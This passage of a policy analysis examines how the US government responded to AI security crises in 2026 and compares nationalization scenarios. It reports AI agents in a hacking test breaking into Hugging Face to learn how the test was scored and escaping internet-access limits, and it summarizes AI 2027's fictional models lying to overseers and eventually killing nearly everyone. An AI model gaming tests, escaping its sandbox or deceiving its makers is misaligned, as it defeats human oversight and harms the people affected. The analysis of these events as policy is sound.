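The controls also made the June order less voluntary in practice. A lab that declines an early review now knows that the government can block its model three days after launch. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, dedicated teams for shared government priorities and a "significant compute allocation." It also asked for legislation that would apply equally to every frontier lab.

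### When the agents were the attackers

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that the agents were probably its own, according to its August technical report. They had been taking a test of hacking ability. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

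Officials were then finishing the review framework that the June order required. They met the August 1 deadline, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, but three days later told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes worries that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about. Even the briefed companies were relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

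Axios also found that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by models they had not yet released. The government had designed its reviews around the danger it saw in Mythos, which was that customers might misuse a model after release. The harm at Hugging Face happened before release, during a company's own tests.

In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer, and that OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing this. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed the pause instead to an agent that got past limits on its internet access on September 20. In either case, it was OpenAI that ordered the pause, not the government.

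### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By then Dario Amodei had called for slower development of new models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed him. Trump dismissed the worries as the work of "negative forces," according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But on September 29 he signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

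The companies promised "robust internal controls," an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing some of this, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

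The accord requires less of the companies than the lowest rung of the ladder does, because the companies hire the auditors who do the checking.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* explains that an order Trump signed on the day of the accord told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. So the force deals with AI in general, and none of its announced duties include building a model.

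Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs from the reported charter: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

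The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. The report is due in the first half of February 2027, and the exact date depends on whether the count starts with Trump's announcement or the adoption of the charter. The charter also proposes studying whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. Such a requirement would fill part of the gap that Axios found, though it would inform officials rather than the public.

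RedState (2026) reports that at its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton had already rejected a pause. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI to aviation, where the government promoted the industry and its safety together. The comparison suggests that the government would supervise private labs, since aviation regulators don't build airliners.

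The Justice Department followed on November 5 with its own task force, led by two officials who report to the attorney general. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. These are ordinary targets for prosecutors, and the task force gives the government no say over what the labs develop.

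Members of Clayton's group met the accord's signatories on December 3 and set dates for its promises. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce a process for preventing models from getting into computer systems in "unexpected ways," which clearly refers to the summer's break-ins. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the government still could not enforce these promises.

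### Suspected espionage around Nvidia

On the day of that meeting, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China and about his past relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Reuters could not reach her for comment (*Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026) stresses that the allegations are unproven.

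American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of the chips into China. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Jensen Huang told the senators that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and had never given her sensitive information. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that he acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China, but said this happened far down the supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part.

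House members questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private on December 1 and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. They told reporters that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

The senators sounded much like the 2024 commission. "Losing this race is not an option," said Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, according to the machine-generated *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). But he wanted to stop chips from going to China, and did not ask the government to build anything. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that his committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to testify on December 17. Nvidia has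 voluntarily stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, and plans to require foreign cloud customers to run software that shows where a chip is being used.

So suspected espionage led to a lot of talk about a race and then to tighter restrictions, as DeepSeek's releases had. But this case only partly tests whether theft could trigger a state project, because it involves chips. A stolen frontier model could immediately give China the result of an American training run, while a smuggled chip adds only a little to its computing power.

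The affair also points to a political obstacle to a state project. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly a quarter after Huang resigned on November 12. Trump then pressed the board to reinstate him, and has acknowledged that the falling stock market was part of the reason. A president this worried about AI shares would probably hesitate to take control of the labs whose spending supports them.

### Oversight instead of a race?

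One reading of 2026 is that security crises lead away from a Manhattan Project, because they make people want to inspect AI companies or slow them down. Events in Congress mostly support this reading. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes congressional proposals that include safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, while Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. A new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

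This reaction makes sense because the dangerous models were American. Officials fear coming second when a rival makes progress, but if an American lab loses control of its own agents, building stronger ones faster seems unlikely to solve the problem.

The administration's response fits the reading less well. It created light oversight and defended it by appealing to competition with other countries. Trump said the Super Intelligence Force exists "to ensure that America continues to lead the World," and Clayton argues that the United States should not back away while other countries carry on. The crises seem to have raised demand for oversight, while the race with China limited how much the White House would accept. Neither pressure produced a state project, but together they could if officials decided that private labs were too careless to trust and that stopping development was too dangerous.

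A crisis in one country may also look different to another country's government. Chinese officials could take the break-in at Hugging Face as proof of what hundreds of American AI agents can do together, and give their own companies more direction and money. Public accounts of the incident show no sign of this, but Beijing would have little reason to announce it.

The evidence covers only eight months under one president, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, expects resistance to regulation to "break dramatically" once it breaks. He is an advocate, but the threshold model also allows for a sudden change.

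### Are the new offices the start of a project?

A second reading is that governments are responding to the crises by creating offices and powers that a later state project would use, as NASA used the aviation agency that came before it. We can check this by comparing what such a project would need with what the 2026 measures created.

| What a state project would need | What the 2026 measures provide |
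|---|---|
| A way to tell which models matter | A classified test, with decisions by the NSA's director |
| Access to models before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Power to stop a release | Export controls, used once |
| Senior officials in one group | The Super Intelligence Force |
| Power over when training starts and stops | Nothing |
| A copy of the model to deploy as it wishes | Nothing |
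| Money and computing power | No announced budget, and some computing power from Anthropic for testing and research |

The items in the top half of the table are real preparation. Roosevelt waited more than two years for a reliable answer on whether a bomb was possible. A president who wanted to know today whether a new model was a serious weapon could ask the NSA and a group that already includes the heads of intelligence and defense. That might save months.

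The bottom half contains everything the definition of a state-led project requires, plus the money that would make it Manhattan-scale. A task force cannot supply any of it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, made a related complaint to CNN, saying the task force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

This reading is also hard to disprove, because almost any office that deals with AI could be useful to a later project. The same offices would be just as useful for enforcing a halt, and they might even make a project less likely. If early access and export controls are enough to manage the danger, officials have less reason to take over a lab. Analysts who expect soft nationalization make this argument. But if those tools fail in public, officials will have a reason to go further and an organization to do it with.

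A defense official who fears that a private lab could switch off his AI in a crisis also has a good reason to want a model the government owns. In a court dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the military and its suppliers could not rely on the company because it might withdraw its models over its views on safety. Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models once they are running on classified systems. An appeals judge said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

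### What a worse crisis might change

None of these crises involved mass deaths or a proven theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Any claim about how the government would react to either is conjecture.

An AI attack with mass casualties would meet every condition for a focusing event, and Congress would probably act within weeks, but it might not create an AGI project. Ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a new law replaced private airport screeners with federal employees, but the airlines stayed private. Similarly, the government might take over security at the frontier labs and leave the research to the companies. Much would depend on the culprit. If criminals had used a model that anyone can download, the likeliest response would be limits on such releases. If AI agents had acted alone, the likeliest response would be a halt. An attack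 by a foreign government would be most likely to lead to a state project, because officials would want both to defend the country and to get ahead of the attacker.

A proven theft of model weights might push harder toward a state project, even if nobody died. American officials who believed they were several months ahead would learn that a rival had the same model. Such a theft is a turning point in some scenarios. The obvious remedy would be to move training to guarded government sites, although Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, was under arrest in London by February 2, 1950, two days after Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb. About five weeks later, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. The arrest came too late to explain his initial decision, but it probably strengthened the case for the secret order.

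If only the intelligence agencies knew about the theft, the president could still use existing powers, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act, but would find it harder to ask Congress for money. Unlike Truman, a president today would have to start with private companies, so the first response to a stolen model would more likely be guards, clearances and federal control over who can enter the company's buildings than a state project.

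## Who in US politics wants state control of AGI development?

A stolen model or a deadly attack could start a state project only if enough people in power wanted one. In 2026 the president, a socialist senator and a left-wing journalist all called for the public to own some or all of the AI companies, but none of them was asking the government to build AGI sooner.

People use the word "nationalization" for two different demands. One is public ownership of some or all of the AI companies' shares, to get the profits or to remove power from their owners. The other is acceleration, with the government putting its money and authority behind a single effort to reach AGI first. A government could own half of a lab and collect the dividends without directing its research. It could also pay private contractors to carry out an entire crash program, which is how Michael Kuiken described the AGI program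 that the 2024 commission recommended.

### A share in the companies

On June 5 Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Part of his base was turning against the industry. Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast had been attacking AI companies for months over copyright and jobs, and polls showed Trump's voters growing uneasy about AI.

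Five days later, according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Trump said he would soon meet "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public. In July, OpenAI proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. A stake that small would not let officials decide what OpenAI trained. Trump's partnership would mainly share profits with the public. It might also speed up AI development a little, because a government that owned shares would lose money if it slowed the companies down.

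Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill, introduced on June 18, that would do this through a one-time tax on the companies' stock. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, the tax would apply to AI and robotics firms with more than $200 million in gross receipts and would override company rules on issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the public half.

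Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests an annual dividend of 5 percent:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress, would vote the shares and could block company decisions. Sanders says Americans must be able to "slow it down." Half the votes would be enough to block a proposal that needed a majority, but not to pass one if every other shareholder objected. The plan could therefore slow AGI as well as redistribute profits. But the dividend would discourage commissioners from voting to halt training, since doing so might cut everyone's annual payment. Sanders's office cites as models the funds of Norway and Alaska, which were both built on oil revenue and where drilling continues.

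Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but reported support in both parties and in the industry for sharing AI profits with the public.

### Seizing the labs

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize AI companies without compensating their owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls this a question of sovereignty. He argues that a few untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction and are embedding it in the security services. Some readers of the original column took it for a bailout proposal, so he republished it with an introduction ruling out any payment to the owners. One reader had told him that France paid owners heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s.

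Ackerman thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control of AGI development. But the power to put defense orders first falls well short of owning the company that fills them. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion, more than six years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

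Ackerman's argument is about who holds power, and he shows no interest in reaching AGI sooner. Whether seizing the labs would slow AGI development depends on who ran them afterward. For now that would be the Trump administration, which has rejected a pause.

### Racing China, with or without the state

Of these proposals, only a state project to beat China is designed to produce AGI faster. Its best-known supporters from the commission, Kuiken and Jacob Helberg, could recommend a program but had no vote in Congress. Members of Congress who talk about the race, including Tim Scott, have mostly asked for cheaper measures such as keeping chips out of China.

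Many people in Washington want to leave AGI development to the private companies already racing to build it. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, which he defines as equity stakes and profit sharing. (Analysts of AI security usually use "soft nationalization" to mean growing government control without a change of ownership.) He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that a government with shares in AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations.

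Thierer's warning about favoritism applies well to Trump's partnership, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a reason to favor it over rivals. The warning is weaker against a crash program that pooled the rival labs' chips. Thierer would have to show that the ideas lost by merging the labs were worth more than the extra computing power, and nobody has measured this.

Thierer would leave the present pace of AI development alone. That pace is already very fast, so opponents of state control are in practice Washington's main supporters of rapid AI development.

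The next table compares the positions, including the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September. The third column shows whether each position meets the two-part test for a state-led project, which requires the government both to control when development starts and stops and to acquire the model.

| Position and supporter | Likely effect on AGI | Would it pass the two-part test? | Would it need a new law? |
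|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with AI companies (Trump) | Mainly moves profits | No | Probably not, if the companies agree |
| Public wealth fund (Sanders) | Moves half the profits, and could slow development | No, because the government gets no copy of the model | Yes |
| Seizure without payment (Ackerman) | Depends on who runs the labs | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Program to beat China (Kuiken, Helberg) | Speeds it up | Depends on the contracts | Yes, to pay for it |
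| Private development with light rules (Thierer) | Keeps today's fast pace | No | No |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | Stops it | No | Yes |

### The bills to slow or stop development

Sanders had started with data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and make the companies share their wealth with the public. They would also have to prevent new data centers from raising household electricity bills or receiving subsidies, and let nearby communities refuse them. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, plus other sites above 20 megawatts with the high-powered or liquid-cooled equipment that AI chips typically need.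 It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium has no exemption for government or military sites. It would block the construction that a Manhattan-scale program needs and stop national laboratories from upgrading their existing AI computers. The bill would slow AGI but not stop it, because AI labs could keep training models in existing data centers and need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance.

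Sanders introduced the bill on March 25 (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, so ten of the 435 House members had signed on (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The two chambers sent the bills, S. 4214 and H.R. 9442, to committee, and as of late August LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) recorded no further action on either.

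Sanders then went further, announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, described the bill as "forthcoming," and the sponsors unveiled it on September 23. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

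*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This is broader than the description in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which covers only systems that exceed human cognitive ability. A system that only matched people would be AGI, so the bill would outlaw what the 2024 commission wanted to build. A strict regulator might also apply the definition to models already on sale. The ban covers any "person or entity," but the summary does not specify whether that includes the federal government.

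Neither bill has come close to passing, and both will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. Sanders plans to try again then, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, taking seven Republican seats in the Senate, including those in Texas, Ohio and South Carolina. The next day, the Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) listed 54 Senate seats for Democrats and allied independents, with two races uncalled.

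NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) says that the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign, so the result was not a verdict on AGI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers. People can vote against a data center because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence. Even so, a member of Congress who proposed dozens of new federal data centers for an AGI program would now have to justify the proposal in light of those results.

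The election gives Democrats control of committees, hearings and the Senate's schedule, but they don't agree on AI policy. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Some want to require a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems after a breach. These ideas have a better chance than a ban, because some Republicans also want tighter rules. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up oversight bills after AI agents escaped from test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

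Trump can still veto anything Congress passes. He told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats with 54 Senate seats would need 13 Republican votes there.

### Who could fund a project, and who could order one?

In the new Congress, a program costing $130 billion a year would need approval from a Democratic House, 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Republicans could have avoided the 60-vote requirement with the budget procedure they used to pass their July 2025 tax and spending law, but they lose that option in January, when they will no longer hold both chambers.

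Only an alliance of members of Congress from both parties who fear China, backed by the president, could plausibly pass such an appropriation, and no such alliance has formed. Democrats who are preparing to investigate Trump have little reason to put him in charge of AGI, so they would probably demand inspections, limits on deployment or a public stake in return for their votes. A project that passed this Congress might therefore combine public ownership with faster development, although few people now want both.

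Trump's coalition, which favors light rules and perhaps a partnership, can act without Congress, as it did with the June order on model reviews and the export controls on Anthropic. Trump could also bargain for shares, since the government has already taken a stake in Intel using grants that Congress had approved for other purposes. As Gioino points out, only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the power Sanders invoked in his December speech on AI belongs to Trump.

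The Pentagon's court dispute with Anthropic is a limited test of how far the executive branch would go. The Pentagon's fear that the company might withdraw its models is a good reason to buy from another supplier, without requiring the government to run a lab. If every leading lab set conditions the military disliked, that fear would be a much stronger argument for a government model.

An executive order cannot fund a Manhattan-scale project. Even under a Defense Production Act priority order, the government must pay for what it buys. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta already have the money, as a fifth of what they plan to spend this year would exceed $130 billion. The president has no clear legal power to direct that spending, but companies facing a Congress that wants to restrict them might let him direct some of it if he agreed to veto the restrictions.

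## How do scenario authors expect the US government to step in?

Scenarios for state control of AGI include dates and mechanisms, so readers can check them against events. In one well-known scenario, the president persuades the heads of rival AI companies to give up their chips in return for a place in a single national effort. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028 in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain almost month by month. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats a "US National Project" as one of four paths the world could take. Analysts who expect soft nationalization describe a slower path, in which a single project may never begin.

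| Scenario | Trigger | Date | Form of control | What the labs do | How officials behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Growing agreement that AGI is near, a frightening demonstration, Chinese spying | Underway between late 2026 and 2028 | Merged labs under government command | Merge more or less voluntarily | Late and clumsy, then forceful |
| AI 2027 | Theft of a model, then a leaked warning | February and October 2027 | Joint committee of executives and officials | Sign contracts to stay in the president's favor | A few know a lot, and the rest know little |
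| Soft nationalization | Each new security worry | None | Rules, inspections and contracts that tighten by stages | Stay private | Avoid taking ownership |
| Barnett and Scher | AI becomes strategically important | None | One project that seeks control of AI worldwide | Left open | Race to stay ahead |

A scenario is not a probability, however plausible each step sounds. Suppose a story has four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

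0.7⁴ ≈ 24 percent

AI 2027 describes dozens of steps and presents them as one of many possible futures. It uses 2027 because its team considered that the most likely single year for AGI. Their median dates were somewhat later, so even at publication they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

### Aschenbrenner's project

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to ignore AGI for too long and then do a great deal at once, a view he bases on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In late February 2020, he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while hardly anyone in power seemed worried. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

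In Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, several developments together lead the government to step in. With each year's models, more scientists, executives and officials come to believe that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration follows, perhaps of an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into critical systems by itself. Aschenbrenner also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final decision. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027.

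Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with cloud companies and labs in a joint venture, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. The researchers would not necessarily become government employees, but a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Even $1 trillion would pay for almost eight years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command over both the work and the finished system, so his project would pass the two-part test for a state-led project even if contractors did all the work.

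COVID is good evidence that Congress can find money quickly. It is weaker evidence that the government would take control of companies, because much of the money was spent on payments and loans, and the vaccine companies stayed private under Operation Warp Speed. Aschenbrenner also argues that the bomb project got going once most scientists believed a bomb was possible. That roughly describes Roosevelt's decision, but Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the unanimous recommendation of his scientific advisers, so a president might not wait for experts to agree.

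Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable "in some form," and leaves open when it will start and whether it will be competent. The phrase "in some form" makes his prediction hard to test, because a large enough set of defense contracts might count, and the Pentagon already has contracts with several labs.

### From a theft to a committee

In AI 2027, China centralizes first. By mid-2026 it has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Hawks in the Communist Party persuade the General Secretary that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China still has too few chips, and its weaker models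 slow its research, so its spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model.

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain shows US officials its new model, Agent-2, in February 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good at hacking as the best humans and triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a staffer writes the president a memo with options that range up to full nationalization. His advisers, who lead technology companies, argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Soon afterward, Chinese agents steal a copy of Agent-2.

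At this point, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to guard OpenBrain and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. It stops short of the takeover Aschenbrenner might expect. In May, OpenBrain's researchers are given two months to get security clearances. By August, AI systems are doing most of the research. OpenBrain still decides what to train, but alarmed officials draft a plan to give it computing power taken from its American rivals. They also ask the Pentagon how it would bomb Chinese data centers.

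Officials get a formal say only in October, after a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The administration is worried about the model, jobs and the company's growing power, so the committee is more a response to the domestic scandal than to the theft.

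OpenBrain's AI has been making algorithmic research ten times faster since June, which is roughly the AIR-10 threshold in the IAPS forecast. At that stage the government has guards in the building but no formal authority over training, so by the IAPS definition a private lab reaches AIR-10 first in this scenario, even though officials are already deeply involved.

### Six votes to four

The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome would change if two members switched their votes.

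In AI 2027's race ending, officials become more involved with AI but lose control of it. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Cabinet members and generals come to rely on Agent-5's advice and talk to it for hours a day. China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president not to stop while he is winning. By mid-2028 the people in charge almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. In 2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone.

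In AI 2027's slowdown ending, outside researchers join OpenBrain, find proof that the AI Agent-4 has been lying, and shut it down. The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead. To protect what remains of it, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to close the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The rivals' leaders join an enlarged committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

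Those ranges would allow officials between a third and two-thirds of the seats. With a minority, they could not decide alone when training starts and stops, unless the president's general authority over the project covered that decision. It is therefore unclear from the text whether this merger would pass the two-part test.

The merger, the story's closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project, happens in the more cautious ending. The government pools the country's chips because it has used up its lead on safety work and wants to regain it. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety work, but people are still at risk from one another. A small committee controls a superintelligence, and the outcome is good for most people only because the committee's members mostly use their power well.

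### Control by stages

Under the soft nationalization model, the government could step in without a theft, leak or vote. The model's proponents list 13 kinds of policy lever, each ranging from mild to intrusive. On management, for example, the government could first ask for regular consultations. It could then set up a joint management committee, as it did with industry in World War I, and later appoint directors or executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee would fall near the middle of that range.

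In this model, officials use whichever policy tools the latest scare seems to require. They have reason to avoid a government takeover, both because it would start a legal and political fight and because they tend to believe that competition put the country ahead. Both reasons are convincing, but the model has no dates or fixed sequence, so almost any new rule could count as confirmation. Its riskiest claim is that officials will nearly always be satisfied with less than a takeover, and only a serious crisis would test that.

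### The national project as a warning

Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to build the ability to halt AI development. They base their US National Project scenario on accounts by Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. In their version, the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development everywhere.

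To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, keep the technology away from terrorists, avoid a war and stay in control of its own systems. It would then have to turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries without letting anyone seize power at home. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of this path against those of three others. "Lock-in" means that a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

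| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from private labs to a national project would reduce only the risk of misuse. It would raise the risks of war and lock-in, and people would be just as likely to lose control of the AI. The ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favor a halt, and someone who trusted government engineers more than company engineers could reasonably rate the first column differently. Barnett and Scher also doubt that private development with few rules can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They agree with Aschenbrenner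 that the government will become more involved, but they want it to prepare for a halt instead of a race.

### What the outcome depends on

The pace of automated research matters most, because it determines how much happens while officials are deciding. Eight months pass in AI 2027 between the theft and the creation of the committee. A month in which AI makes algorithmic research ten times faster is worth ten months of unaided work. Using the latest speed given in the text for each month from February to September 2027, the total is:

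3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 10 + 10 + 25 + 50 = 110 months

So the government's eight-month delay sets it back about nine years of research. At the scenario's early 2026 pace, when AI made this research 1.5 times faster, the same delay would have set it back one year. These figures cover only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The authors think AI's advance past human ability, which takes about a year in the scenario, could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. A government would have years to hold hearings and pass laws at the slow end, but only ten weeks at the fast end, less than the four months Truman took to decide on the hydrogen bomb.

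Officials also have to know what is happening before they can step in. In AI 2027, only about 250 people, apart from Chinese spies, know what Agent-2 can do in January 2027. About 50 of them work for the government, and they depend on OpenBrain for most of what they know. Aschenbrenner treats when the government will realize what is happening as one of the main unknowns, and would like it to be a couple of years before AI starts to automate its own improvement.

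The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI could give officials their own view of the technology. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. That deadline happens to fall just before the month in which the fictional president receives his memo. Lawfare points out that the law does not define AGI, although an earlier draft did. The legal think tank LawAI reports that drafts of the next defense act cover autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI.

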